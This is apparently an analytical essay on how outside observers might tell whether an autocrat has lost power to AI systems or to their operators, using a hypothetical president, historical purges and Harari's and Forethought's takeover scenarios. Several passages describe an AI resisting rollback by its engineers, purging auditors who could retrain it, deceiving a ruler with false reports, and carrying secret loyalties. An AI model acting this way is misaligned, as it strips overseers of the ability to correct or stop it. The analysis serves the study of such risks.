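# How to tell whether an AI system or the people who run it have taken power from a ruler

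## What it means for a ruler to lose power to a machine or to its operators

An autocrat who governs through artificial intelligence depends on the systems that watch, advise and carry out orders for him, and on the engineers and security officials who run those systems. He could lose power to either and become a figurehead, who keeps the office but no longer decides what the state does in his name. Generals, ministers and relatives have reduced many rulers to this position. Nobody has documented a case in which an AI system did so, although AI agents acted without human direction in several incidents in 2026, and hardly anyone has written about how an outsider would recognise such a case. Much of what anyone can say about AI systems taking power from rulers is therefore prediction.

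In a hypothetical case, a president is in his nineteenth year of office. Some years ago he handed police dispatch, border control, officer vetting and the freezing of bank accounts to one AI system, run by about forty engineers. He now signs a decree freeing a governor he had jailed, but the governor stays in his cell. He dismisses the interior minister, but the minister's pass still opens the ministry's doors. He orders two brigades back to barracks, but they do not move. Meanwhile, the system keeps issuing arrest lists and moving checkpoints. Each order has a valid signature, and officials carry it out because it looks like every other order of the past few years.

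In one account of that spring, the head of the directorate and two generals changed the permissions in February so that anything the president signs waits for an approval that they never give. The system works as configured, and the three men rule the country.

In the other account, nobody plotted against the president. The system's training rewarded it for keeping the state stable, and it came to classify the president's orders as a source of instability and stopped acting on them. The engineers noticed and tried to restore last year's version, but their changes did not hold. They have told nobody, because a regime like this one punishes whoever reports the fault. An ambassador across the street sees the same governor in the same cell in both accounts.

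### Four explanations, and drift

The people at the directorate are operators, meaning engineers and security officials who can configure, retrain, direct or stop the AI systems a regime depends on. The word covers a general whose order would shut the system down as well as a programmer with the password. It excludes auditors and inspectors, whose job is to restrain the systems rather than direct them. Operators have an override, which is the working ability to stop an AI system, change it or reverse its decisions, and the president may have lost his. A president with constitutional authority to shut a system down still has no override if using that authority has no effect.

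The most ordinary explanation of the scene is that the ruler still decides and has only delegated. Autocrats sign orders they do not mean. For example, a president might sign a governor's release to please a foreign visitor, then phone the prison and tell it to ignore the order. His system would then appear to defy him while carrying out his real wishes.

In capture by operators, a group of operators makes the decisions and the AI systems carry out its wishes, even if they act without step-by-step orders. Capture by AI requires that the systems' behaviour determines what the state does, that this behaviour follows no person's instructions, and that neither the ruler nor the operators can reverse it. A system that defies everyone for a few hours until an engineer disconnects it has malfunctioned, but it has not captured the state. The definition does not require the system to want power or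 have any inner life.

In mixed capture, operators hold the visible power but follow aims or advice from the AI system, knowingly or not. The head of the directorate may believe he is ruling. But he may have acted in February because the system reported a plot against him, and he may have picked every policy since from a list the system generated.

| Explanation | Who settles what the state does | Does the ruler have an override? | Do the operators? |
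|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The ruler | Yes | Yes, on his behalf |
| Capture by operators | A group of operators | No | Yes |
| Capture by AI | The systems' behaviour | No | No |
| Mixed capture | Operators, on aims or advice from the AI | No | Perhaps, but they see no reason to use it |

A system with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition trained into it to serve a particular person or group, is the hardest case to classify. It counts as capture by operators, because someone with the ability to configure or retrain the system put the loyalty there and chose whom it would serve. (If it serves the ruler himself, he has lost nothing.) The case is hard to recognise because the system may deceive the president, ignore most of its own engineers and act for months without instructions, so that from outside it looks much like a machine with purposes of its own. The definitions above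 also give an awkward result if a colonel plants the loyalty for his own benefit and then dies, and the system goes on protecting his interests in ways that no living engineer can reverse. The case then becomes capture by AI, even though the system's code has not changed.

Drift is separate from the four because nobody directs it. Ministries buy systems from different suppliers, each system reacts to the outputs of the others, officials approve recommendations unread, and after some years the state does things that no person chose. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a similar case outside government. Facebook set its algorithms to keep people on the site longer, and trial and error led them to promote hatred and outrage. He cites an estimate from Facebook's own research that the algorithm itself had started 53 percent of the videos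 people watched in Myanmar in the period before the massacres of the Rohingya.

Harari offers this as an example of AI making decisions, but "drift" seems the better word because the company could still rewrite the algorithm. In drift, somebody has a working override and does not use it, often because nobody has noticed that there is anything to stop. If our president were facing drift, one determined order to the directorate would free the governor.

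### How an autocrat's power could pass to his machines

Autocrats faced a version of this problem long before computers. *Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) explains that repression takes a great deal of labour and, over time, more and more money, and that the resources that let police and soldiers crush the opposition also let them turn on the regime. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the agent, here the security forces, has means and interests that the principal, here the ruler, cannot fully supervise. Machines that do police work seem to offer rulers a way to avoid this problem.

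In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, Harari expects AI to worsen an old danger for autocrats, which is losing power to those close to them. He describes a dictatorship as a centralised information network, in which reports flow to one hub and orders flow out of it. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors, wives and cousins assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Whoever controls the ruler controls the empire, he argues, and autocrats, who tend to be extremely paranoid, are fairly easy to manipulate. Harari told Spotmedia that in a dictatorship an AI "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual". An AI that had learned to manipulate an American president might still face resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies.

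*Nexus* (2024) argues that the easiest way for an AI to seize power is by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius", in a passage that the Reddit user katxwoods copied out in *The easiest way for an AI to seize power*. Tiberius, the second Roman emperor, withdrew to the island of Capri in his late sixties and left Rome largely to Sejanus, the commander of his guard, whose soldiers carried much of the imperial correspondence. Sejanus came close to ruling the empire by controlling who and what reached the emperor. In 31 CE, Tiberius sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was killed the same day.

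Tiberius could still override his prefect by getting a letter past him to another officer willing to act on it. If an AI system had handled all of the emperor's post, that letter would have gone through it too.

*Nexus* also includes a thought experiment about how a ruler might yield power to an algorithm, summarised in *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari* on Pedro Doria's wiki. A "Surveillance and Security Algorithm" wakes a dictator to warn him that his defence minister is about to stage a coup. He may die if he ignores a true warning, but if he acts on it, he has accepted the algorithm's authority over life and death. The algorithm doesn't need to be conscious to gain this authority, so long as the ruler has no other way of finding out what is happening. He could set up a body to check the algorithm, but one with enough expertise and independence to do so could also check him, so he alternates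 between fearing the underling and fearing the algorithm. In another remark, Harari says the only thing still missing for such a takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up.

A ruler who acts on the algorithm's warning, even if it is bad advice, still makes the decision and has not yet been captured, as long as his refusal would take effect. But if he sees only what the algorithm shows him, he may never have reason to refuse, and then nobody, including him, knows whether his refusal would take effect.

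Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review, dismisses Harari's forecasts as guesswork and quotes his admission in the book that "these are all wild speculations". It also objects that he assumes nobody will ever deploy countermeasures and overestimates how malleable people's beliefs are. The objection about countermeasures seems especially strong for autocrats. A ruler who has lasted nineteen years by setting his security services against one another may well do the same with his machines, and paranoia might as easily make him slower to trust an algorithm as quicker to believe it. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, reports that Harari presents the chapter as a warning, not a prediction.

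The story also leaves out who trained the Surveillance and Security Algorithm, which is a larger gap for anyone trying to tell machines from their operators. If the head of intelligence trained it, he may have invented the coup to remove the defence minister as a rival. A dictator is vulnerable to the people who run a machine for most of the same reasons he is vulnerable to the machine.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a democratic or autocratic state. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators rely on others, such as soldiers and civil servants, which spreads power around. An AI workforce could remove this reliance on people if its makers built it to be singularly loyal, meaning that it would obey only one person or a small group.

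The loyalty could also be secret. The report describes how it might spread. The head of an AI company could direct his AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the one after, until systems with that loyalty run military equipment. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them, as proofs of concept. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than their rivals' at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and cyberattack, a danger that doesn't require planting loyalties in anyone else's machines. They wrote in April 2025 that all of this depends on AI much more capable than the systems of that time.

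AI systems that are loyal to a single person can protect a sitting autocrat or endanger him. He has less to fear from his generals than any ruler before him if the systems obey only him. But if they obey whoever holds the credentials, the possible traitors are a few dozen people rather than an army, and they need far fewer accomplices to betray him.

Forethought points out that the risk of a coup exists whether or not developers manage to align AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals they intend. This makes human coups harder to tell apart from machine takeovers. If the developers succeed, the plotters have obedient tools. If they fail without noticing, the plotters may stage their coup with systems that only appear to obey. Such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the systems take power themselves.

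So the two threats can develop in the same way for a long time, with the same engineers in the building and the same president shut out of it. An observer could correctly conclude in March that the operators have taken power, and that could no longer be true by the following spring if the AI has since taken control from them. The report also notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. If that is right, the AI in any such coup will probably have looked obedient to the people closest to it, so the operators' sincere belief that they are in charge is only limited evidence that they are.

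### What turns on the answer

Suppose the ambassador wants a prisoner released. If the president still decides, she should talk to him. If operators have captured the state, his approval will do little, but the operators have families, bank accounts, rivals and a fear of prosecution. Her government can offer them asylum or threaten them with sanctions, and they can make and keep promises.

Under capture by AI, foreign governments may have nobody to negotiate with. Harari observes, according to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, that a regime can jail, torture or kill a dissident but can't do any of this to a bot. Foreign ministries would have the same difficulty putting pressure on an AI system. They might learn by experiment which actions change its behaviour, but nobody knows whether it would keep any commitment it made. Mixed capture would be worse in one respect, because diplomacy would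 appear to have succeeded. An ambassador would reach an agreement with people who seemed to have full authority, and they would then ask their system whether to honour it.

The remedy also depends on who holds power. If operators have taken the president's power, removing them and giving him working credentials may well restore it. But if one of them has planted a secret loyalty in the system, it will remain after he is arrested, and somebody will have to find it and retrain or replace the system. If the AI has captured the state, arresting the operators removes the people with the best chance of regaining control. Under mixed capture, arresting them leaves the AI in place to advise the next officials. And if the president had only delegated, an outside power that helps to remove his operators has mistakenly attacked a functioning government.

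Even a government that would be glad to see an autocrat gone needs to know who or what has replaced him. Whether anyone should want him restored is a separate question.

### How much one observation can tell

Observers outside the country cannot inspect the system, so they have to rely on signs, some of which are far stronger evidence than others. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the sign under the first explanation divided by the probability of seeing it under the second.

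Say that the head of the directorate goes on state television and announces a new tax in his own name. An analyst puts the chance of seeing this at 30 percent if operators have captured the state and at 5 percent if the AI has. Both figures are invented, and a real analyst would argue over them. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6. Writing *O* for capture by operators, *A* for capture by AI and *E* for the broadcast, the rule for using it is

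$$\frac{P(O \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(O)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid O)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

In words, the odds after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An analyst who had thought the two explanations equally likely, and had ruled out the others, would now hold odds of six to one, or a probability of about 86 percent for capture by operators. (Even odds are themselves a generous starting point, or prior probability, for something that has no recorded case.)

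A ruler's disappearance from public view is the sign newspapers would notice first, but it is weak evidence of whether the operators or the system took power. The president has not appeared in public for four months. Operators who had sidelined him would want to keep him off camera because he might say so, and the analyst puts the chance of such an absence at 60 percent if they are in charge. A system that ran his diary, his communications and the palace doors could also keep him out of sight, or he might go into hiding because he had come to fear his own machines. She puts the chance of the absence at 50 percent if the system is in charge. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which moves her from even odds to about 55 percent that the operators are in charge.

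The president's long absence is better evidence about whether the president has lost power than about whether the machine or its operators took it. If a ruler who has only delegated power would disappear for that long 10 percent of the time, the absence is five or six times as probable under either kind of capture as under delegation. But the 10 percent is a rough estimate, and it should probably be a good deal higher for a ruler who is old, ill or afraid of assassins. Tiberius, for example, never returned to Rome after he left for Capri, yet about five years into his absence he could still destroy the most powerful man in the city.

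## What purges and promotions show

A purge gives an observer more evidence than a ruler's absence does, because it comes with names, jobs and dates. Suppose that in April the official gazette in our president's country announces eleven dismissals. Those dismissed are the AI system's chief auditor, all six of her staff, three engineers who know how to restore last year's version of the software, and a general whose order would cut the power to the data centre. Every notice carries the president's signature.

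If the head of the directorate and his two generals changed the permissions in February, they have good reason to want these eleven people out. The auditors could find the change, the engineers could undo it, and the third general could make it irrelevant. Removing them also lets the three men give the jobs to their friends.

The list fits capture by AI just as well. A system whose behaviour keeps it in control will stay in control longer if nobody is left who can inspect, retrain or stop it, whichever faction those people belong to. This system wouldn't have to dismiss anyone itself, because it vets officials. If it gave a series of auditors bad loyalty scores, a minister who believed the scores would draw up the dismissal papers in good faith.

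The audit office could also empty gradually without anyone intending it. Vetting software might flag anyone who opens many sensitive files at odd hours, which auditors do as part of their job.

### What research on purges has found

Most departures from an autocrat's government mean little. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, studied autocratic cabinets between 1967 and 2020 and found that the typical dictatorship dismisses about one in seven of its top officials each year and moves about as many to other posts. Rulers dismiss some officials because they are rivals, and others because of old age or on a whim. At a rate of one in seven, a directorate of forty engineers would lose about six in an ordinary year, so the three engineers on the April list are unremarkable. The loss of the whole audit office in a day is harder to explain as ordinary turnover.

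One might expect dictators to purge when they feel most threatened. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that they purge when the threat is temporarily low, because a purge can provoke the coup that it is meant to prevent. The argument rests on a game with two periods. In the first period the dictator chooses how hard to purge, a number *c* that starts at zero. The elite, meaning the people with enough armed force to overthrow him, can respond with an immediate coup, which succeeds with probability *p*₁. If they wait, the purge takes effect, and a later coup succeeds with probability *p*₂/(1 + *c*), where *p*₂ is the chance they would have had without the purge. They put up with the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off:

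$$p_1 \le \frac{p_2}{1+c} \quad\text{or}\quad c \le \frac{p_2}{p_1} - 1$$

Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding this year and a 50 percent chance next year. The dictator can then purge up to *c* = 1.5, which cuts next year's chance to 20 percent. If the officers are already as strong as they will ever be, they will not tolerate any purge.

To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. The data cover purges of people with access to armed force and exclude dismissals for incompetence. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Leaders who had come to power in a coup, and so had just shown that they had enough armed support, were more likely than others to purge during roughly their first six years. This held even when Sudduth excluded purges of officers tied to the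 previous government. Leaders also purged more, and removed higher-ranking people, when the estimated risk of a coup fell below the usual level for their country.

*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) examines which individuals dictators remove, using data on 572 members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta. Dictators purged 31.7 percent of the founders, who entered these bodies when the regime began, and 10.5 percent of those who joined later. Goldring and Matthews attribute the gap to founders having bargained for their posts from a position of strength, hired subordinates who depend on them, and come to know one another during the seizure of power. Of the 46 founders they purged, dictators jailed 23 and executed two. They executed 20 of the 45 later arrivals they purged. The 16 bodies are not a random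 sample, but the main result held when Goldring and Matthews dropped each one in turn.

Failed coups lead to a different kind of purge. *The Morning After*, a JOP Blog post by Laure Bokobza and four colleagues, summarises their study of more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships. In the year after a failed coup, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet. The added risk of removal was greatest for the highest-ranking ministers and those for defence and diplomacy, especially if they were new to the post or outside the dictator's party. Loyal veterans with minor portfolios faced no added risk.

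Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reproduced these results and found them largely robust. The effect on the cabinet as a whole lost statistical significance in one model that combined all the original controls with measures of how well a regime had protected itself against coups. It also lost significance when they replaced actual failed coups with the estimated risk of a coup and compared each leader only with himself.

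### How far the findings apply to engineers

None of these studies covered the people who run a regime's computers. Sudduth counted only those with access to force, and Goldring and Matthews left out technocrats because they usually have little power. An engineer who controls police dispatch is a technocrat with access to force, so he fits neither dataset. The studies are also about rulers who purge their subordinates, while in our president's country the operators may be purging people in his name. The reasoning should still apply to any group that holds power and fears losing it.

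The finding about founders probably carries over best. The head of the directorate and the two generals who plotted with him are the founders of a small new regime, and each knows how the others took power. Founders of ordinary human regimes fall at three times the rate of their successors, so if one of the generals disappears next year, that would be quite normal for a clique. It would not by itself show that the machine had turned on its operators.

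The findings about timing apply less well to engineers who run AI systems. Sudduth's model assumes that a purge takes effect slowly, because a dismissed officer still has allies in the army. When Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999, the army arrested Sharif within 17 hours. An engineer's power lies mostly in his access credentials, and whoever dismisses him can cancel those before he finds out. Someone purging engineers therefore has less need to wait until they are weak, so the date of the purge is weaker evidence of who was strong at the time.

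Victims' jobs are only limited evidence that an AI system was behind a purge. Research on failed coups shows that human rulers also purge by job, targeting the posts that control force. In a state that runs its police through an AI system, those include posts in the directorate. An autocrat who had just survived a coup attempt might well clear it out without any prompting from the system.

### Whether the victims share a job or a network

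Whether trusted officials keep their posts can help show if the operators or the AI system has taken power. In the study of failed coups that Oswald and colleagues describe, a minister's loyalty mattered more than his portfolio, and rulers left men they trusted in dangerous posts. A clique of operators should do the same. An AI system protecting its own position would have no reason to, because a loyal auditor can find a fault in it as easily as a disloyal one.

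The most informative people are those whose jobs and networks suggest opposite fates. Suppose the head of the directorate has a nephew in the audit office with full access to the system, and his main rival has a protégé who runs the staff canteen. A clique would keep the nephew and remove the canteen manager. If the AI had taken power, the nephew would go and the canteen manager would probably stay. If both go, or neither does, an observer learns little from the purge about who is behind it.

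This comparison needs job titles and biographies that record where people studied, who promoted them and whom they married. It fails when job and network coincide, as they would if the audit office had recruited everyone from the rival's home province. The engineers who built the system pose the same problem, since they are usually both the best connected staff and the best able to retrain it.

The loss of the audit office is weak evidence of capture by AI, because a clique hiding an illegal change to the permissions would also remove any inspector it didn't trust, from any faction. But the three men still have to run the country through the system, and each has reason to worry that one of the others has altered it since February, so they need auditors of their own. A clique should therefore refill the audit office, probably quite soon, with people it trusts who know enough to do the work.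 Under capture by AI, the posts would stay empty or go to people without the skill or access to inspect anything.

Secret loyalties are an exception. If a colonel has secretly made the system loyal to himself, every competent inspector is a danger to him, including those who work for his fellow plotters. He would remove the auditors and not replace them, as a system protecting itself would. The best clue might be that one man, and perhaps a helper, keep their access while everyone else who had it loses it.

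### Who gains, and when

A clique of operators usually has favours to repay, so its members' associates should turn up in posts that have nothing to do with AI, such as those in the customs service or the state bank. An AI system's hold on power probably wouldn't depend on who fills those posts.

Promotions inside the directorate are harder to interpret, because an AI that needs people to replace its hardware, guard its buildings and sign its warrants would reward loyal operators, just as a human clique would. If the vetting system gave high scores to engineers who approved everything it produced, they would rise together and look like a faction. The difference would show when someone tried to use the override. The leader of a clique can order engineers to restore an older version of the system and keep his job. If the AI had taken power, an operator who proposed the same thing should fall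 from favour, however obedient he had been. Outsiders will seldom hear about such a proposal, but they might notice that a recently promoted engineer lost his job soon after announcing an upgrade.

The timing of dismissals also helps. A clique should dismiss people after quarrels over money, appointments or the succession, while dismissals that protect an AI system should cluster before planned audits and changes of model. Dismissals before audits are weak evidence of which is happening, for the reason already given. Dismissals before model changes are better evidence, because operators have little to fear from a new model that they will train and configure themselves. If people keep losing their jobs just before upgrades that the head of the directorate ordered, the dismissals probably don't benefit him.

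The dates of dismissals can mislead an observer in two ways. Sudduth's results suggest that people in power often wait until a rival is weak before they remove him, so a purge with no recent quarrel behind it may still be an ordinary human purge. And if audits take place every quarter, every dismissal falls within about six and a half weeks of one, so the observer has to check whether dismissals fall closer to audits than they would by chance.

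Under mixed capture, a clique would benefit from the purges and promotions, just as it would if people alone had taken power. The difference would be where the accusations came from. The head of the directorate might remove one of his own generals because the system reported a plot, as in Harari's story about the dictator and his defence minister. If all the evidence against the general and the next three people removed came from the system, the clique may be purging its own members on the system's advice.

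### China's generals

The purge of China's military leadership shows how specialists handle this kind of evidence when only humans are suspected of taking power. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, had seven members in 2022. The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) counts two as of 4 November 2026. They are Xi Jinping, who chairs the commission, and Zhang Shengmin, a former head of its discipline body.

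The most surprising victim was Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, whom many had considered a close ally of Xi. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Both men lost their seats on the parallel state commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (2026) reports that China announced their removal on 21 September and accused them of disloyalty and corruption. In late October the party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions.

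Even the size of the purge is uncertain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, keeps a database of senior officers whom Xi has purged or may have purged since 2022, which lists 101 up to 20 February (CSIS 2026). The Cipher Brief counts 36 of these as ousted by the authorities and 65 as missing or "potentially purged". Fravel, in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, puts the number of top posts at about 176. The confirmed cases equal about a fifth of that figure, but the full list equals more than half. Anyone counting dismissals at our president's directorate would have the same trouble with engineers who stop coming to work.

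Newser's *In a Surprise, Xi Ousts His Most Trusted Commander* (2026) describes American officials and China-watchers asking whether Xi acted out of strength or fear. The best argument for strength is that he faced no backlash. Sudduth's *Double-Edged Swords* (2026) notes that Xi removed five of the six generals on the commission, and argues that top-level purges without a backlash leave a leader stronger because the remaining officers conclude that resistance is hopeless. Across countries, a military purge within the past three years reduces the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13 percent.

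An essay in the Journal of Democracy adds that outsiders had misread earlier purges. When Xi's loyalists began to lose their posts, many observers concluded that he was losing control, and some expected Zhang Youxia to challenge and stop him. Xi then purged Zhang. Some of the evidence for a split had been very weak. ISDP's *Command without Trust* describes how commentators treated missing references to Xi in a second version of Zhang's speeches as evidence, although editors at the state news agency had made the cuts and Zhang never openly contradicted Xi.

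One reason to see the purge as a sign of weakness is what Xi had to give up. Deccan Herald's *How China's leader lost faith in his generals* observes that he ousted a general with battle experience who had helped to remake the army, and was left with an "inquisitor" as his only colleague on the commission. A specialist quoted there thinks that Xi's rule is entering a late stage, with Xi increasingly worried about his inner circle. Tang (2026), in *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge*, interprets the official statements as signs of disagreements over training and even open resistance to Xi's orders. A leader in full control should not have met open resistance from his most senior general. Baturo and Olar's finding that dismissals raise a dictator's risk of losing office, while reshuffles lower it, also supports this view. Their result and Sudduth's may both be right,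 because they count dismissals of top officials in general, while Sudduth's figure is for military purges.

Strength and fear are also more compatible than the debate suggests. In Sudduth's model, a dictator purges only if his rivals are weak now and he expects them to be stronger later, so a successful purge is a sign of both present strength and worry about the future. It is better evidence of who can dismiss people today than of how secure that person feels.

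Specialists also disagree about whether officers are purged because of the jobs they held or the networks they belonged to. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, studied the biographies of the purged officers and found more support for a clean-up of corruption-prone parts of the military than for a fight between factions. ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* traces the current wave to investigations of procurement in the equipment department and the Rocket Force, the branch in charge of missiles, which fits that finding. However, RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia’s Purge Could Mean for China’s 21st Party Congress* (2026) finds accusations of faction-building in the official language. Jerdén, Johansson and Ledberg (2026), in *Making sense of Zhang Youxia’s downfall*, collected expert assessments and found that most analysts saw Zhang's removal chiefly as a power struggle in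 which Xi sidelined a man with too much influence.

Wuthnow's method seems the better guide to the purge as a whole, because biographies are harder to tailor to an audience than official accusations are. But he and the analysts may be explaining different things, since a purge can begin with officials whose jobs control money and end with one man who has become too powerful. An observer of the directorate should likewise find out which jobs the victims share. An anti-corruption drive would hit the officials who buy the computer chips, while a system protecting itself would have no reason to remove a buyer for taking bribes.

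The Chinese case also weakens one sign of capture by AI, an audit office left empty. The party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister and commission member, in June 2024, and more than two years later five of the commission's seven seats were still empty. Human rulers evidently leave important posts vacant for long periods too. An empty audit office is therefore weak evidence of capture unless the regime is filling its other vacancies at the normal speed.

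Zhang Shengmin, who survived the purge, made his career investigating other officers, and he joined the Politburo at the October plenum. People who carry out purges need investigators like him. If an AI system had taken power, investigators of people might still do well, because their work removes people, while the staff who inspect AI systems disappeared. If both groups are doing well, a human is probably giving the orders.

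### Purge patterns and the explanations they favour

The judgements in this table come from reasoning. Nobody has measured any of these patterns in a state that runs on AI.

| Pattern | Explanation it favours | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Departures of about one in seven a year, scattered across jobs and factions | None | Ordinary turnover |
| The president's rivals fall and his own friends take their posts | Delegation | Operators who keep his friends in view as a staged signal |
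| Victims share a patron or home region, and the operators' associates replace them | Capture by operators | Mixed capture |
| The clique's founding members fall out in its first few years | Capture by operators | Mixed capture, if only the system's reports incriminate them |
| The regime refills the audit office quickly with skilled people whom the operators trust | Capture by operators | Delegation, if they are the president's people |
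| Everyone able to inspect or retrain the system goes, including the operators' relatives | Capture by AI | A secret loyalty, or drift in the vetting software |
| Posts that oversee the AI stay empty while other vacancies fill at normal speed | Capture by AI, weakly | A secret loyalty, or a shortage of skilled people |
| Favoured operators lose their jobs soon after they propose retraining or an older version | Capture by AI | A quarrel within the clique over who controls the new model |
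| Members of the clique fall one after another on accusations that only the system supplied | Mixed capture | An operator who fabricates the system's reports |
| Holders of posts that control force fall soon after a failed coup | Delegation or capture by operators | A false report of a coup from the system |

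## Who can reach the ruler and who can reach the machines

The dismissal of the eleven people on the April list ended their access to the AI system but did not change who can walk into the president's study. An observer has to distinguish these two kinds of access. People with access to the ruler can shape what he knows and can pass on or withhold his orders. People with access to the machines can change what the state does, whatever the ruler thinks. A private secretary may have ready access to the president but none to the machines, while an engineer who has never met him may have ready access to the machines.

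### The corridor to the power-holder

The German jurist Carl Schmitt made the best-known argument about access to rulers in *Dialogue on Power and Access to the Holder of Power* (1954), which is available in English in his *Dialogues on Power and Space*. Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*.

Even an absolute monarch gets tired, falls ill and grows old, and he can take in only a small fraction of the true and false reports around him. He depends on the people who inform him, so each of them, whether a minister or a valet, already has a share of his power. People with indirect influence gather around every ruler and fight over who controls access to him. The more power he concentrates in himself, the harder they fight and the fewer people he can reach directly.

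Rulers who resent this dependence tend to become dependent on someone else. Schmitt mentions the caliph Harun al-Rashid, who visited Baghdad's taverns in disguise to hear the truth, and Frederick the Great, who came to speak openly only to his valet. Schmitt thinks good institutions can curb abuses of the corridor but cannot get rid of it.

Schmitt's best example is Otto von Bismarck's resignation as German chancellor in March 1890. Bismarck and the young Kaiser Wilhelm II disagreed about many policies, but Schmitt points out that the resignation letter centers on a dispute about procedure. Bismarck claimed the right to receive anyone he liked, but denied that the Kaiser could hear a minister's report unless Bismarck was in the room.

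Sharing a ruler's power is far from capturing it. Frederick's valet stayed loyal, and Wilhelm dismissed Bismarck. *In the Antechamber of Power* (2023) goes further than Schmitt's critics usually do and treats the antechamber as the place where power is divided from the start. If that is right, no ruler has ever decided everything, and it would be a mistake to call our president a figurehead just because he doesn't decide everything. It would be fairer to compare what he can get done now with what he could get done five years ago.

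Control of the corridor is also weak evidence of whether people or machines have taken over, because a system that writes the president's briefings controls it as firmly as a private secretary would. At the end of the dialogue, Schmitt argued that the hand holding an atomic bomb is less a person's hand than a part of the apparatus that builds and uses the bomb, and that the power of such weapons outgrows both their inventors and their users. That seems too strong, because in August 1991 control of the world's largest nuclear arsenal depended on a few identifiable men and a telephone line.

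### Stalin, Salazar and Gorbachev

Historians can measure access to Stalin unusually well because his secretaries recorded who entered his Kremlin office and when they left, and the notebooks for 1924 to 1953 survive. The historian Wheatcroft used data on Stalin's contacts, in that office and in formal meetings, to study how he worked with his senior colleagues. He found that for most of the period Stalin made decisions quite collegially, with a group Wheatcroft calls "Team-Stalin". As Stalin aged, he drew away from the upper elite, and the system became a "degenerate tyranny".

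The notebooks show several members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, going in and out of Stalin's office throughout the years when its meetings became rare. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *All Stalin's Men*, the Politburo met on average 46 times a year between 1930 and 1936, but much less often after 1932. *Stalin as Prime Minister* (2019) adds that it seems not to have met at all in the two years before the German invasion of 1941. Someone who had only the committee's calendar might think that its members had lost their influence.

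The notebooks also show a stream of visitors to Stalin from before six o'clock on the first morning of the invasion and for most of the following week, which contradicts Nikita Khrushchev's famous claim that Stalin stopped governing for a long time after it began. They have no entries for 29 and 30 June. The gap may reflect a collapse, or Stalin may simply have been elsewhere, since the notebooks cover only one office and omit meetings at his country house and telephone calls.

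Nobody outside our president's palace has notebooks like these. Observers have published lists of audiences, motorcades, and officials who boast about having seen him. Even a perfect list would show only who was in the room, and some rulers keep receiving visitors long after they have lost power.

António de Oliveira Salazar, who had governed Portugal since 1932, suffered a brain haemorrhage in 1968, and that September the country's president replaced him with Marcelo Caetano. Salazar recovered enough to hold conversations, but nobody told him he had lost his job. Former ministers visited him and discussed affairs of state as though he were still in charge. In a 1969 interview with a French newspaper, he spoke of Caetano as someone outside the government. He died in 1970, and it remains uncertain how much he had guessed.

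Schmitt's dialogue mentions friends who rule the world from a paralysed man's bedside. The friends at Salazar's bedside had no such power, because Caetano was governing from an office across the city. Everyone in Portugal knew this, though Salazar himself may not have. A ruler's sincere statement that he is in charge is therefore poor evidence, and an observer would do better to check whether his decisions are carried out. Salazar's household and several former ministers had to keep up the pretence that he still ruled. An AI system that already wrote a president's briefings could send him false reports that officials had carried out his orders, and it might need no human accomplices. Nobody has documented a case of this.

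Mikhail Gorbachev, by contrast, knew he had been cut off. On the afternoon of 18 August 1991 he was at his holiday house in Crimea when his guards announced visitors from Moscow. He picked up one telephone after another and found every line dead, including the one he used as commander-in-chief. The visitors included his chief of staff and the head of the KGB department that guarded him. They wanted him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, so they kept him shut in the house, and the next morning the plotters announced that he was too ill to govern.

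Officers with a portable terminal for the nuclear command system, known as the briefcase, always stayed close to Gorbachev. They lost their link to the General Staff when the telephones failed, and they took the briefcase back to Moscow the next day. This left him unable to order or forbid a launch. The defence minister, who was one of the plotters, and the chief of the General Staff had the other two terminals. Accounts differ on whether they could have launched weapons without Gorbachev.

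By 21 August 1991 the coup was collapsing, and some of the plotters flew to Crimea to see Gorbachev. He refused to receive them until they reconnected his telephones. Once they had, he called Moscow, and people there followed his orders again. He had formally remained commander-in-chief throughout the coup, but for three days he could not override the plotters because other people controlled his telephone lines.

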